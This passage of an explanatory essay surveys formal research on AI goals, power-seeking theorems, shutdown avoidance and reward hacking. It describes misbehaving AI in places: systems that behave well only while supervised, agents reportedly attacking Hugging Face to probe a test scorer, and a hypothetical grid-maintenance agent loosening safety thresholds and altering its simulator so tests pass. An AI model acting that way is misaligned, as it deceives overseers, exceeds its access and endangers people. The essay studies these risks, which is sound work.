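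MEG gives the twitching robot a score of zero for room temperature, because a system always scores zero for something it cannot affect. The robot gets the maximum score only if we measure its goals with respect to its own movements, and any behaviour without randomness would do the same. The result therefore depends heavily on which variables we choose, and a system's score can be misleadingly low if we overlook the variable it really aims at. MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to score a language model with respect to the text it produces.

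In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a grid of 40 squares beside a cliff to reach a goal. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8. When the goal covered four squares along each of two edges, the score for that goal fell to 18.9, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system was trying. A neural network that searched for the most predictive utility function still found one that scored about 35. Even in a world this small, the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour described a narrower goal than the one it was optimising, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares.

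### What a competent agent must know

The tests so far are ways to identify a system's goal from its behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead use an agent's behaviour and goals to infer what it knows. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that any agent that does well enough across a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment.

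Suppose a lever opens a door on 70% of pulls, but we don't know the figure. We have an agent pull the lever 100 times and let it choose whether to aim for at most *k* openings or for more than *k*. A competent agent chooses "more than *k*" while *k* is small and switches when *k* reaches about 70, so we can estimate the probability from where it switches. More pulls give a more precise estimate, and we can use similar choices to learn how the rest of the environment works. An agent that is competent only at one-step goals need not know any of this.

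The theorem uses "contain" in a weak sense. It shows that somebody could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, not that a separate component holds it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. AIQI, the universal agent without a world model, is therefore not a counterexample, and in any case it pursues one stream of reward rather than a variety of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and chance.

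The theorem takes goals as given, and a world model does not supply them. But the theorem counts against one version of the claim that AI only imitates, since a system that reliably reaches distant goals must encode what its actions lead to. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* goes further and claims that long-term competence is more or less the same thing as wanting, in the sense of observable behaviour. The more a system's success depends on revising its plans around obstacles, the more consistently it steers the world towards particular states. One reader replied that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X, since it might answer the same question about Y equally well, so the aim comes from the person who asks. This reply works for a system that only answers questions, but it is weaker for one that carries out the answer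 over days, as many AI agents now do.

### Goals in language models

Researchers have begun to measure goal-directedness directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the best available ones as the task changes. The agent handled changes that didn't affect the task's difficulty, and tasks that required intermediate goals. It did worse on harder tasks and was sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. A system with bad goals might behave well when doing so serves those goals, so the study also uses probes, simple programs that try to read goal-related information from the network's internal activity.

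These experiments give the model a goal, whereas *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a learning task from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or did surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. The task is artificial, and newer models may differ, but the result suggests that Cashmore is right that AI systems lack human drives, and that they can still have goals of some other kind.

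### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This would mean that intelligence alone does not ensure that a superintelligence's goals, if it has any, are good. Some philosophers have argued for a conflicting view, that any rational agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis but says it is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Armstrong therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. He then distinguishes the stronger claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more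 or less any remaining goal from the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible goals extremely little.

Armstrong's simplest construction uses AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises whatever reward it receives. Every measurable goal can be turned into a reward, so there is an AIXI for each one. AIXI can't run on a real computer, so he imagines asking an agent with AIXI's powers to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve the same goal. If the agent can do this, such a machine is possible.

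Armstrong then argues that anyone who rejects the thesis must believe there is some goal *G* that no efficient machine could have. They must also believe that a human society with a million years and enormous resources would fail to build a machine with that goal, even if a powerful being threatened to destroy everyone if they failed, and that no kind of training or course of evolution could produce one. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

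He gives more concrete arguments for human-level AI. If a design has a separate slot for its utility function, we can put in any function we like. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a digital copy of a person's brain would share that person's goals. Most current AI has no separate slot for a utility function, and nobody has digitally copied a human brain, so these arguments also concern what is possible in principle.

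The constructions are convincing if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals effectively, as Armstrong defines it. The design argument is less independent than it looks, because it assumes that the ideal designer would succeed. Someone who counts the ability to choose worthwhile goals as part of intelligence, as Klainerman does, can still reject the thesis. But changing the definition doesn't remove the danger, because a machine that was very good at achieving goals and very bad at judging them would be just as hard to stop.

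According to Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, the thesis once seemed to be a core motivation for many predictions of doom. It can't support them alone, because it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and predicting doom requires knowing which ones training will produce. Similarly, a pack of cards can be in any order, but new packs leave the factory sorted, so we need to know about the factory to predict the order of the cards.

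Armstrong agrees. He writes that a specific team will build the first AIs with specific methods, probably aiming at a narrow target, and that the thesis mainly warns that team that an AI will not have good goals just because it is intelligent. Which goals training produces is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* points out that InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, acquired a more general tendency to obey. The essay accepts that future systems will probably have goals more general than their training tasks, but doubts that this implies goals broad enough to threaten civilisation. Tarsney likewise treats the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals as a separate premise in the argument for catastrophe, and thinks it is unclear whether that premise is true.

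## Would most goals lead an agent to seek power?

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that we can predict some of what a superintelligence would do even if its goal could be almost anything, because some things help with nearly every goal. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips will do better if they keep running, keep their present goals and get more computers. Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence and listed five such aims: self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Later writers grouped most of these under the heading of power.

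Bostrom's claim allows exceptions, which are easy to find. An agent that wants to be switched off has no reason to keep itself running. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve itself would only delay the milk. To state Bostrom's claim mathematically, we have to define both "most goals" and "power".

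Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published an early formal model in 2016. They divided the world into regions and let an agent decide at each step how to spend resources across them. Suppose an agent cares only about how many digits of π a computer in one region calculates, and is indifferent to a forest in another. Felling the forest costs 2 units of energy and yields 5. The agent will fell it, even without disliking it, because doing so gains 3 units for the computer. If felling cost 6 units, the agent would leave the forest alone. But the model relies on detailed rules about how regions change and how resources produce more resources, and Tarsney points out that such a result gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

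### How to measure power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems about Markov decision processes that cover many more environments.

Suppose a robot stands at the door of a house. It can switch itself off permanently or go into the kitchen. From the kitchen it can move to the garden and back, or stay in either place for any length of time, but it can't return to the door.

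A visit distribution lists how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted by γ. At γ = 0.5, a robot that starts in the kitchen and stays there makes 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 discounted visits to the kitchen. If it goes straight to the garden and stays, it makes 1 discounted visit to each. If it alternates, it makes 4/3 to the kitchen and 2/3 to the garden. We get a policy's return by multiplying the visits to each state by that state's reward and adding up the results. So, as far as reward is concerned, an agent's options are the visit distributions it can choose from, and from the off state it has only one.

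Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take the best return the agent can get from a state under each reward function and average it over many reward functions. They also subtract the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

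where *V*\*(*s*) is the best return from state *s* and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of ½, the average of a single reward. The kitchen has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two rewards, because the robot can settle wherever the reward is higher.

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If we average only over reward functions that give reward for being off, the off state has the most power. This is the difficulty Bertrand raised with his chords, since "a range of goals" doesn't specify how to weight the goals.

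### Counting the ways to assign rewards

Turner and colleagues take any reward function, consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states, and count how many of these permutations favour each action. This avoids having to choose a distribution. For the house, suppose the rewards are 10, 5 and 0 and γ is 0.9. The reward at the door makes no difference because the robot gets it either way, so there are six permutations to consider. The returns below start from the robot's first step away from the door.

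| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Return if it switches off | Best return if it goes in | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 50 | off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 45 | off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 100 | go in |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 | go in |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 100 | go in |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 95 | go in |

Going in is optimal for four permutations and switching off for two. We can see why without calculating every return. If we take a row in which switching off is better and swap the rewards for "off" and "kitchen", the robot can get in the kitchen what it would have got by switching off, so going in is now better. This swap turns the first row into the third and the second into the fifth. So each permutation for which switching off is optimal has its own partner for which going in is optimal.

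The general theorem uses the same pairing. Suppose two actions lead to separate parts of the environment that the agent can't reach in any other way. Suppose also that swapping some pairs of states turns the set of options after the second action into part of the set after the first. Then, for every discount rate and reward function, at least as many permutations of the rewards make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. Under similar conditions, the first action also leads to at least as much power for most permutations.

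"At least as many" can mean a tie. At γ = 0.25, a reward of 10 in the garden comes too late to be worth waiting for, so the fourth row switches sides and the count is three against three. The results apply most broadly to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. If such an agent can choose among several states where it could stay forever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them, and being switched off is usually one of these states. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

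An optimal agent sometimes chooses an action that leads to less power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one move leads to a power of ¾ and another to ⅔, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Similarly, a motorway to three towns gives a driver more options than a lane to two of them, but if the lane is quicker, only drivers bound for the third town need the motorway. The theorems also assume that the agent sees the whole state and acts optimally, which real systems rarely do.

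*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. Its result requires only a decision procedure that we can redirect by changing its settings, such as its reward function. If every setting that leads to shutdown has *n* rearrangements of its own that lead elsewhere, then at least *n* times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown. In the house example, *n* is 2 at γ = 0.9, because we can swap the reward for "off" with the kitchen's or the garden's.

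This condition is very broad. A device with a dial from 1 to 6 that switches itself off only at 1 meets it, with *n* equal to 5, even though it has no goals. The result is therefore about how many settings lead to each outcome. To predict what a machine will do, we also need to know how somebody chooses the setting.

### Goals that fit the training

AI developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked how much of the result still holds if training has already ruled out many goals.

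A goal is training-compatible if the agent's behaviour during training was optimal for it. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. Its behaviour in training fit both the goal "reach the coin" and the goal "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose a trained agent finds itself in a new state from which it can't get back to any state it saw in training, and one of its actions would shut it down. The rewards of unseen states had no effect on its training, so we can permute them and the goal will still be compatible with that training. Let *n* be the number of reachable states that the agent can visit often enough for its discounted visits to add up to more than 1. Krakovna and Kramar prove that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals lead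 the agent to avoid shutdown. With a discount factor of γ, a state that the agent reaches on its second step and never leaves gets γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) discounted visits, so it counts if γ is above ½. With nine such states the proportion is at least 90%, and with 99 it is at least 99%.

Part of this comes from how the model treats shutdown. The shutdown state gives its reward only once, whereas the off state in the house example kept giving it. Other states can give rewards repeatedly, and no reward is negative. If rewards could be negative, an agent that could expect only negative rewards from staying on would do best to shut down.

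A more important assumption is that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. Krakovna and Kramar list this among the simplifications they would like others to relax. In CoinRun, "go to the end" is far simpler than a goal that assigns an unrelated number to every unseen screen, but the assumption makes them equally likely. If training favours simple goals, the proportion of compatible goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown may be a poor estimate of the probability that a trained agent will do so.

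### Random goals in a decision tree

Agents in Tarsney's model maximise expected utility rather than discounted rewards. They act in a decision tree, where choices and chance events lead to final outcomes, and each strategy gives a lottery over those outcomes. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

He represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by a random utility function. Its distribution can be anything that meets three conditions:

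- Reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes does not make a utility function more or less likely.
- The distribution does not rule out any region of possible utility functions.
- The agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if, under every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose an option with more of it as an option with less. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more power, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. Tarsney proves which of these conditions each of four definitions of power meets.

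| One option gives more power than another if it offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and more | strict |
| every lottery the other offers, with room to spare in every direction | absolute |
| the same as the first row, after we relabel the outcomes | weak |
| the same as the second row, after we relabel the outcomes | strict |

Suppose there are three prizes. One option lets the agent give any prize a 50% chance, with 25% for each of the others. A second option lets it give any prize 60%, with 20% for each of the others. Every agent that prefers one prize to another will choose the second option, because it offers a higher chance of whichever prize the agent likes most.

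These definitions cover several items on Bostrom's list. If an agent is destroyed, the outcome is whatever happens without it. If the agent could get the same outcome by surviving and doing nothing, then surviving gives it at least as much power as being destroyed. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it.

Gallow objects that some definitions make it a tautology that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without sacrificing anything, it will help, but so would an ability to dance that required no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but have consequences for behaviour. An agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain power of the second kind, and may do so for the first kind. This is a good answer, though in real choices one option rarely offers everything the other does and more; people who become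 rich or famous, for example, usually give up some privacy.

### Why no scale can rank every option

Tarsney proves that no scale can assign every position a number for its power such that a random agent would usually prefer the position with the higher number. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving a ⅓ chance of each of the others. Another lets it give any one outcome a ½ chance, leaving a ⅙ chance of each of the others. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two agents.

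| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Some distributions that meet Tarsney's three conditions almost always produce agents very like the first, and others almost always produce agents very like the second. Whichever option we rank higher, the ranking will be wrong for one of these distributions. To predict the choice, we therefore need to know something about how the agent got its goals.

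The problem does not arise for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power gives both agents an expected utility of 1, the maximum. Near-absolute power is worth almost as much, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

Whether an agent would take a risk to get absolute power depends on its alternatives. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leads to an outcome worth 0. Its expected utility is *p*, so the agent will try if its safe alternative is worth less than *p*. If that alternative is an equal chance of each of the four outcomes, it is worth ¾ to the easy-to-please agent and ¼ to the hard-to-please one, so only the hard-to-please agent tries when *p* is ½, but both try when *p* is 0.9.

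Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks it may predict relatively little about AI agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful agents have many rivals and seeking power carries great risks. He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends order a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves it to others to work out formally when such conflict leads one agent to disempower another.

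### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also imagines a superintelligence with random desires, but he is more sceptical. He assumes that the expected strength of its desire is the same for every outcome, that the actual strength is as likely to be above this level as the same distance below it, and that its desires for different outcomes are independent. Under these assumptions, in a one-off choice between any two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one.

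With three or more actions, some are more likely than others to be the best. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome for certain and another leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The second action's expected utility is an average of four random values, so it varies half as much as the first's. The first action is more likely to have the highest expected utility, and also more likely to have the lowest. The agent is therefore biased towards actions whose outcomes are more certain.

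Gallow finds two other biases in choices that unfold over time. One favours options that allow more choices later. For example, an agent might be offered five prizes one by one, where taking a prize ends the game. If the agent's desires for the prizes come from the same distribution, the first prize is its favourite with probability ⅕, so it waits with probability ⅘.

The other bias favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *A* and *B*, but can first alter its desires so that it will certainly choose *A*. Keeping its desires leaves two possible outcomes, and altering them leaves one. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be best, keeping its desires has a two-in-three chance of being the better choice. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent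 to preserve its goals. Their claim is compatible with Gallow's result, which concerns only what is likely.

Gallow denies that these biases amount to what Bostrom predicted. An agent that favours options with more later choices may even risk its life. If a safe option ends the game, while each round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, the agent will lean towards roulette. Better technology and a cleverer mind may also make the future less predictable, so the bias against chance could make an agent less likely to seek them. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's claim contains some truth but is mostly false.

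The result about one-off choices does little to weaken the case for instrumental convergence, because people gather resources for later choices. For choices that unfold over time, much depends on what counts as a different outcome, as it did in the money pump argument. Suppose an agent can take either a ticket to Paris or a voucher that it can exchange for a ticket to Paris or Rome. If it cares only where it goes, it never does worse by taking the voucher. Gallow allows that it may also care how it gets there. There are then three outcomes (Paris by ticket, Paris by voucher and Rome by voucher), and the plain ticket leads to the best of them one time in three. The voucher is still more likely to lead to the best outcome, but the bias towards it is weaker.

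When readers pressed him online, Gallow answered that being more numerous favours plans to seek power, but being less predictable counts against them, and he had no idea which effect would be larger. Tarsney similarly concluded that some predictions need more information about the agent.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad thinks a case for existential risk needs a version of instrumental convergence that he calls catastrophic goal pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

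Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish this claim. It shows that most permutations favour avoiding shutdown, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. An agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals may have a benign goal, such as saving the whales. Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance matters mainly at a later stage of the argument. If we already knew that a system was trying to disempower humanity, shutdown avoidance would explain why we couldn't simply turn it off.

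The best reply is that the scruples in the bank example come from caring about other people. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has no such scruples about the forest, and Tarsney's result suggests that a very capable agent could find near-absolute power worth the risk. Together, these points explain how an agent could cause a catastrophe, but only if it places too little value on human beings. None of the theorems shows that AI systems will be like that, so the remaining dispute is about whether training will produce such agents.

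Thorstad's next objection uses an invented environment called Dreamland. He replaces the single off state with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. Suppose the robot's house has ten such states in place of "off", along with the kitchen and the garden. If all twelve rewards are different, a very patient robot will want to settle in the state with the highest reward, which is in Dreamland for ten out of every twelve permutations of the rewards. Most agents will now choose to count sheep forever, by the same reasoning that implied agents would avoid shutdown.

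Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with two bad options. If they accept the prediction, they must also accept that engineers can make AI safe by building a Dreamland. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they can no longer predict how an agent will behave by counting the states on each side.

A defender can take the second option and still keep part of the argument. Most goals that people worry about concern the outside world, where the difference between a factory and a forest matters for many goals, unlike the difference between counting one sheep and counting another. It is reasonable to expect more differences that matter in this way outside shutdown than inside it. But this expectation is a bridge principle about which differences matter to an agent, and we can't derive it by counting the states in a diagram.

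Thorstad's last objection applies even if we count the right states. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose that someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most permutations would favour a crime, but the person would be no more dangerous. Thorstad expects a superintelligence with a reasonable capacity for moral learning to be like this person. He also reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. An answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a system would do with a long task and the tools to carry it out.

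Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers Thorstad's objection, because it counts only goals that fit the training. But among those goals, it still treats every permutation as equally likely. Ngo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that training could make matters worse. A system with bad goals that expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour will behave well during training and earn high rewards, which reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. This answers Thorstad more directly, because it describes how training could produce dangerous goals. But the argument is informal and assumes that the system already has bad goals and understands its situation.

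Thorstad draws two lessons about method. Researchers should say precisely what they mean by power and then show that power in that sense could lead to catastrophe. They should also stop trying to derive alarming conclusions from almost no assumptions about AI agents, a lesson he sums up as "nothing from nothing". He wants assumptions about how a system is built, what it can learn and what environment it trains in. Gallow's results support this advice, as does Tarsney's proof that no scale ranks every option, although Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence.

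Some evidence of this sort now comes from incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how their test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Such incidents can show that trained agents sometimes seek access they were not given because it would help with something else, so they bear on whether agents pursue power that would be useful to them. They can't confirm or refute the theorems, and they provide little evidence about most goals, because these agents were working on similar tasks and trying to satisfy the same scorer. To test the claim about most goals, researchers would have to train many systems towards different goals under similar conditions and record how often each sought more access than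 its task required.

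## Does a slightly wrong objective become more dangerous as the agent improves?

The theorems about power-seeking treat an agent's goal as if it were drawn at random. Designers have a specific goal in mind, but they usually have to give the agent a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they want. In one boat-racing video game, the proxy was the score, and the AI system learned to spin in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the course. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Its usual wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

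### A budget with something left out

Suppose a robot divides a village's water supply of 100 units a day between a crop and drinking water. Each doubling of either amount is worth one point to the villagers, so the value of a division is log₂(crop water) + log₂(drinking water). The robot's objective counts only the crop.

| Crop water (the proxy) | Drinking water | Value to the villagers |
|---|---|---|
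| 10 | 90 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 11.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 3.3 |

The crop is short of water at first, so a weak robot that can divert only 40 units makes the villagers better off. Anyone who checked on it then would conclude that the crop was a good measure. A stronger robot diverts more. Going from 99 to 99.9 units raises the proxy by less than 1% but makes the villagers worse off by more than twice what they gained from the first 40 units.

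Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this can happen with any objective that leaves something out. In their model a person values several attributes of the world, and the robot's objective rises with some of them and ignores the rest. More of any attribute is always better, but each also uses up a limited resource. The theorem has two further conditions:

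- For every level of value *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact. Roughly, if we push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worth less than *u*.
- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

If the robot then pursues its objective to the limit, the person ends up with a value of *u* or less, no matter how low we set *u*. The water example fits if we take the logarithms as the attributes, since logarithms have no minimum.

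Both conditions matter. If a law guaranteed 10 units of drinking water, the robot would stop at the third row of the table, and the villagers would be no worse off than at the start. If the villagers valued the two uses at the same constant rate, the set would not be compact, and diverting water would not make them worse off.

The theorem does not cover an objective that includes everything but gets the weights wrong. A robot that gave the crop three times its proper weight would settle on 75 units for the crop and 25 for drinking, which is worth 10.9, and would stay there however capable it became. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) identifies a core assumption in arguments that AI is dangerous, which is that if we modify an accurate description of human values and then optimise for it, the result will have no value by the original description. In the village, this is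 true if the modification leaves something out but false if it only changes the weights, so the assumption needs an argument about which mistakes designers are likely to make.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when a proxy reward is safe to optimise, whatever path the optimisation takes. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

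"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because the omitted room is never worth more than a room the proxy counts. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

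Even the better proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and is worth 1, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

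A policy's return is the sum of its discounted visits to each state, weighted by the rewards, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of possible visits in which returns rise fastest. If two reward functions define different directions, some small change of policy always raises one return and lowers the other. The same is true among policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy, because there is still room for small changes among them.

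If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. It also extends the analysis to agents that have the right reward but an imperfect model of how the world works. Such an agent can also prefer the worse of two policies, even when choosing from a finite list, though the paper derives a planning horizon within which any such mistake stays small.

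These results are less alarming than they sound. The robot with the wrong weights has a hackable objective, since it ranks 75 units for the crop above an even split, yet it leaves the villagers better off than they were. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They also note that the definition counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward ranks solving climate change below washing a plate, which does no harm because the robot would not solve climate change anyway. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that never had much to do with the goal. The theorem is best taken as a reason not to look for a perfectly safe proxy, and it does not estimate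 how much damage an imperfect one will do.

### When a penalty for straying helps

Developers seldom train a language model to maximise a reward alone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for differing from the original, trusted model. The penalty is usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trusted model gives each response a probability *Q* and the new one gives it *P*, the divergence is the sum of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*) over all responses.

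Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied whether that penalty protects the true objective. They split each response's score into its real usefulness and the reward model's error. Whether the penalty protects the objective depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is heavy if the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error's size grows.

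Suppose the new model produces an error of size *x* once in every *x* responses, and these errors alone raise its average score by about one point. The table gives the KL divergence for two kinds of tail.

| Size of error, *x* | Heavy tail: trusted model makes it with probability 1/*x*³ | Light tail: with probability e^(−*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

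When errors have a heavy tail, a given gain in average score takes less KL divergence from the trusted model if it comes from bigger errors, because the trusted model already makes huge errors now and then and the new model only has to make them slightly more often. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed error, some policies have an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. If usefulness itself has a light tail, those policies are hardly more useful than the trusted model. With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the errors are also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the model more and more useful.

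Training may not find the bad policies, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. But Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that real usefulness falls after a certain amount of optimisation, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the response's quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. For example, a reward model might be right on average at every level of quality but noisy only for mediocre responses. Nearly all of the very highest scores would then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

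There are partial remedies. A cap on the reward rules out extreme scores, but a trading system with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence keeps the score from inflating without limit for some heavy tails where the KL penalty fails. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) generate several responses to a prompt, estimate the tail of their scores and choose more cautiously when it is heavy. This did better than a fixed degree of caution on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. Each remedy requires some knowledge of the errors, and the most extreme errors are the hardest to sample.

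### Judging outcomes or judging actions

A result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) applies to a much broader class of objectives. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only the outcome, however the agent brought it about. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. A designer can use a consequentialist objective to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But the agent then earns the reward for any method that produces the specified outcome, including methods nobody thought to forbid.

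Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would be much safer, because it would struggle to get any code change accepted.

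Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One has an untrained neural network for a policy, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen objective, so it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The researchers assume that the second result is far worse on average, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the two.

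Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that an objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ *D*/*p*.

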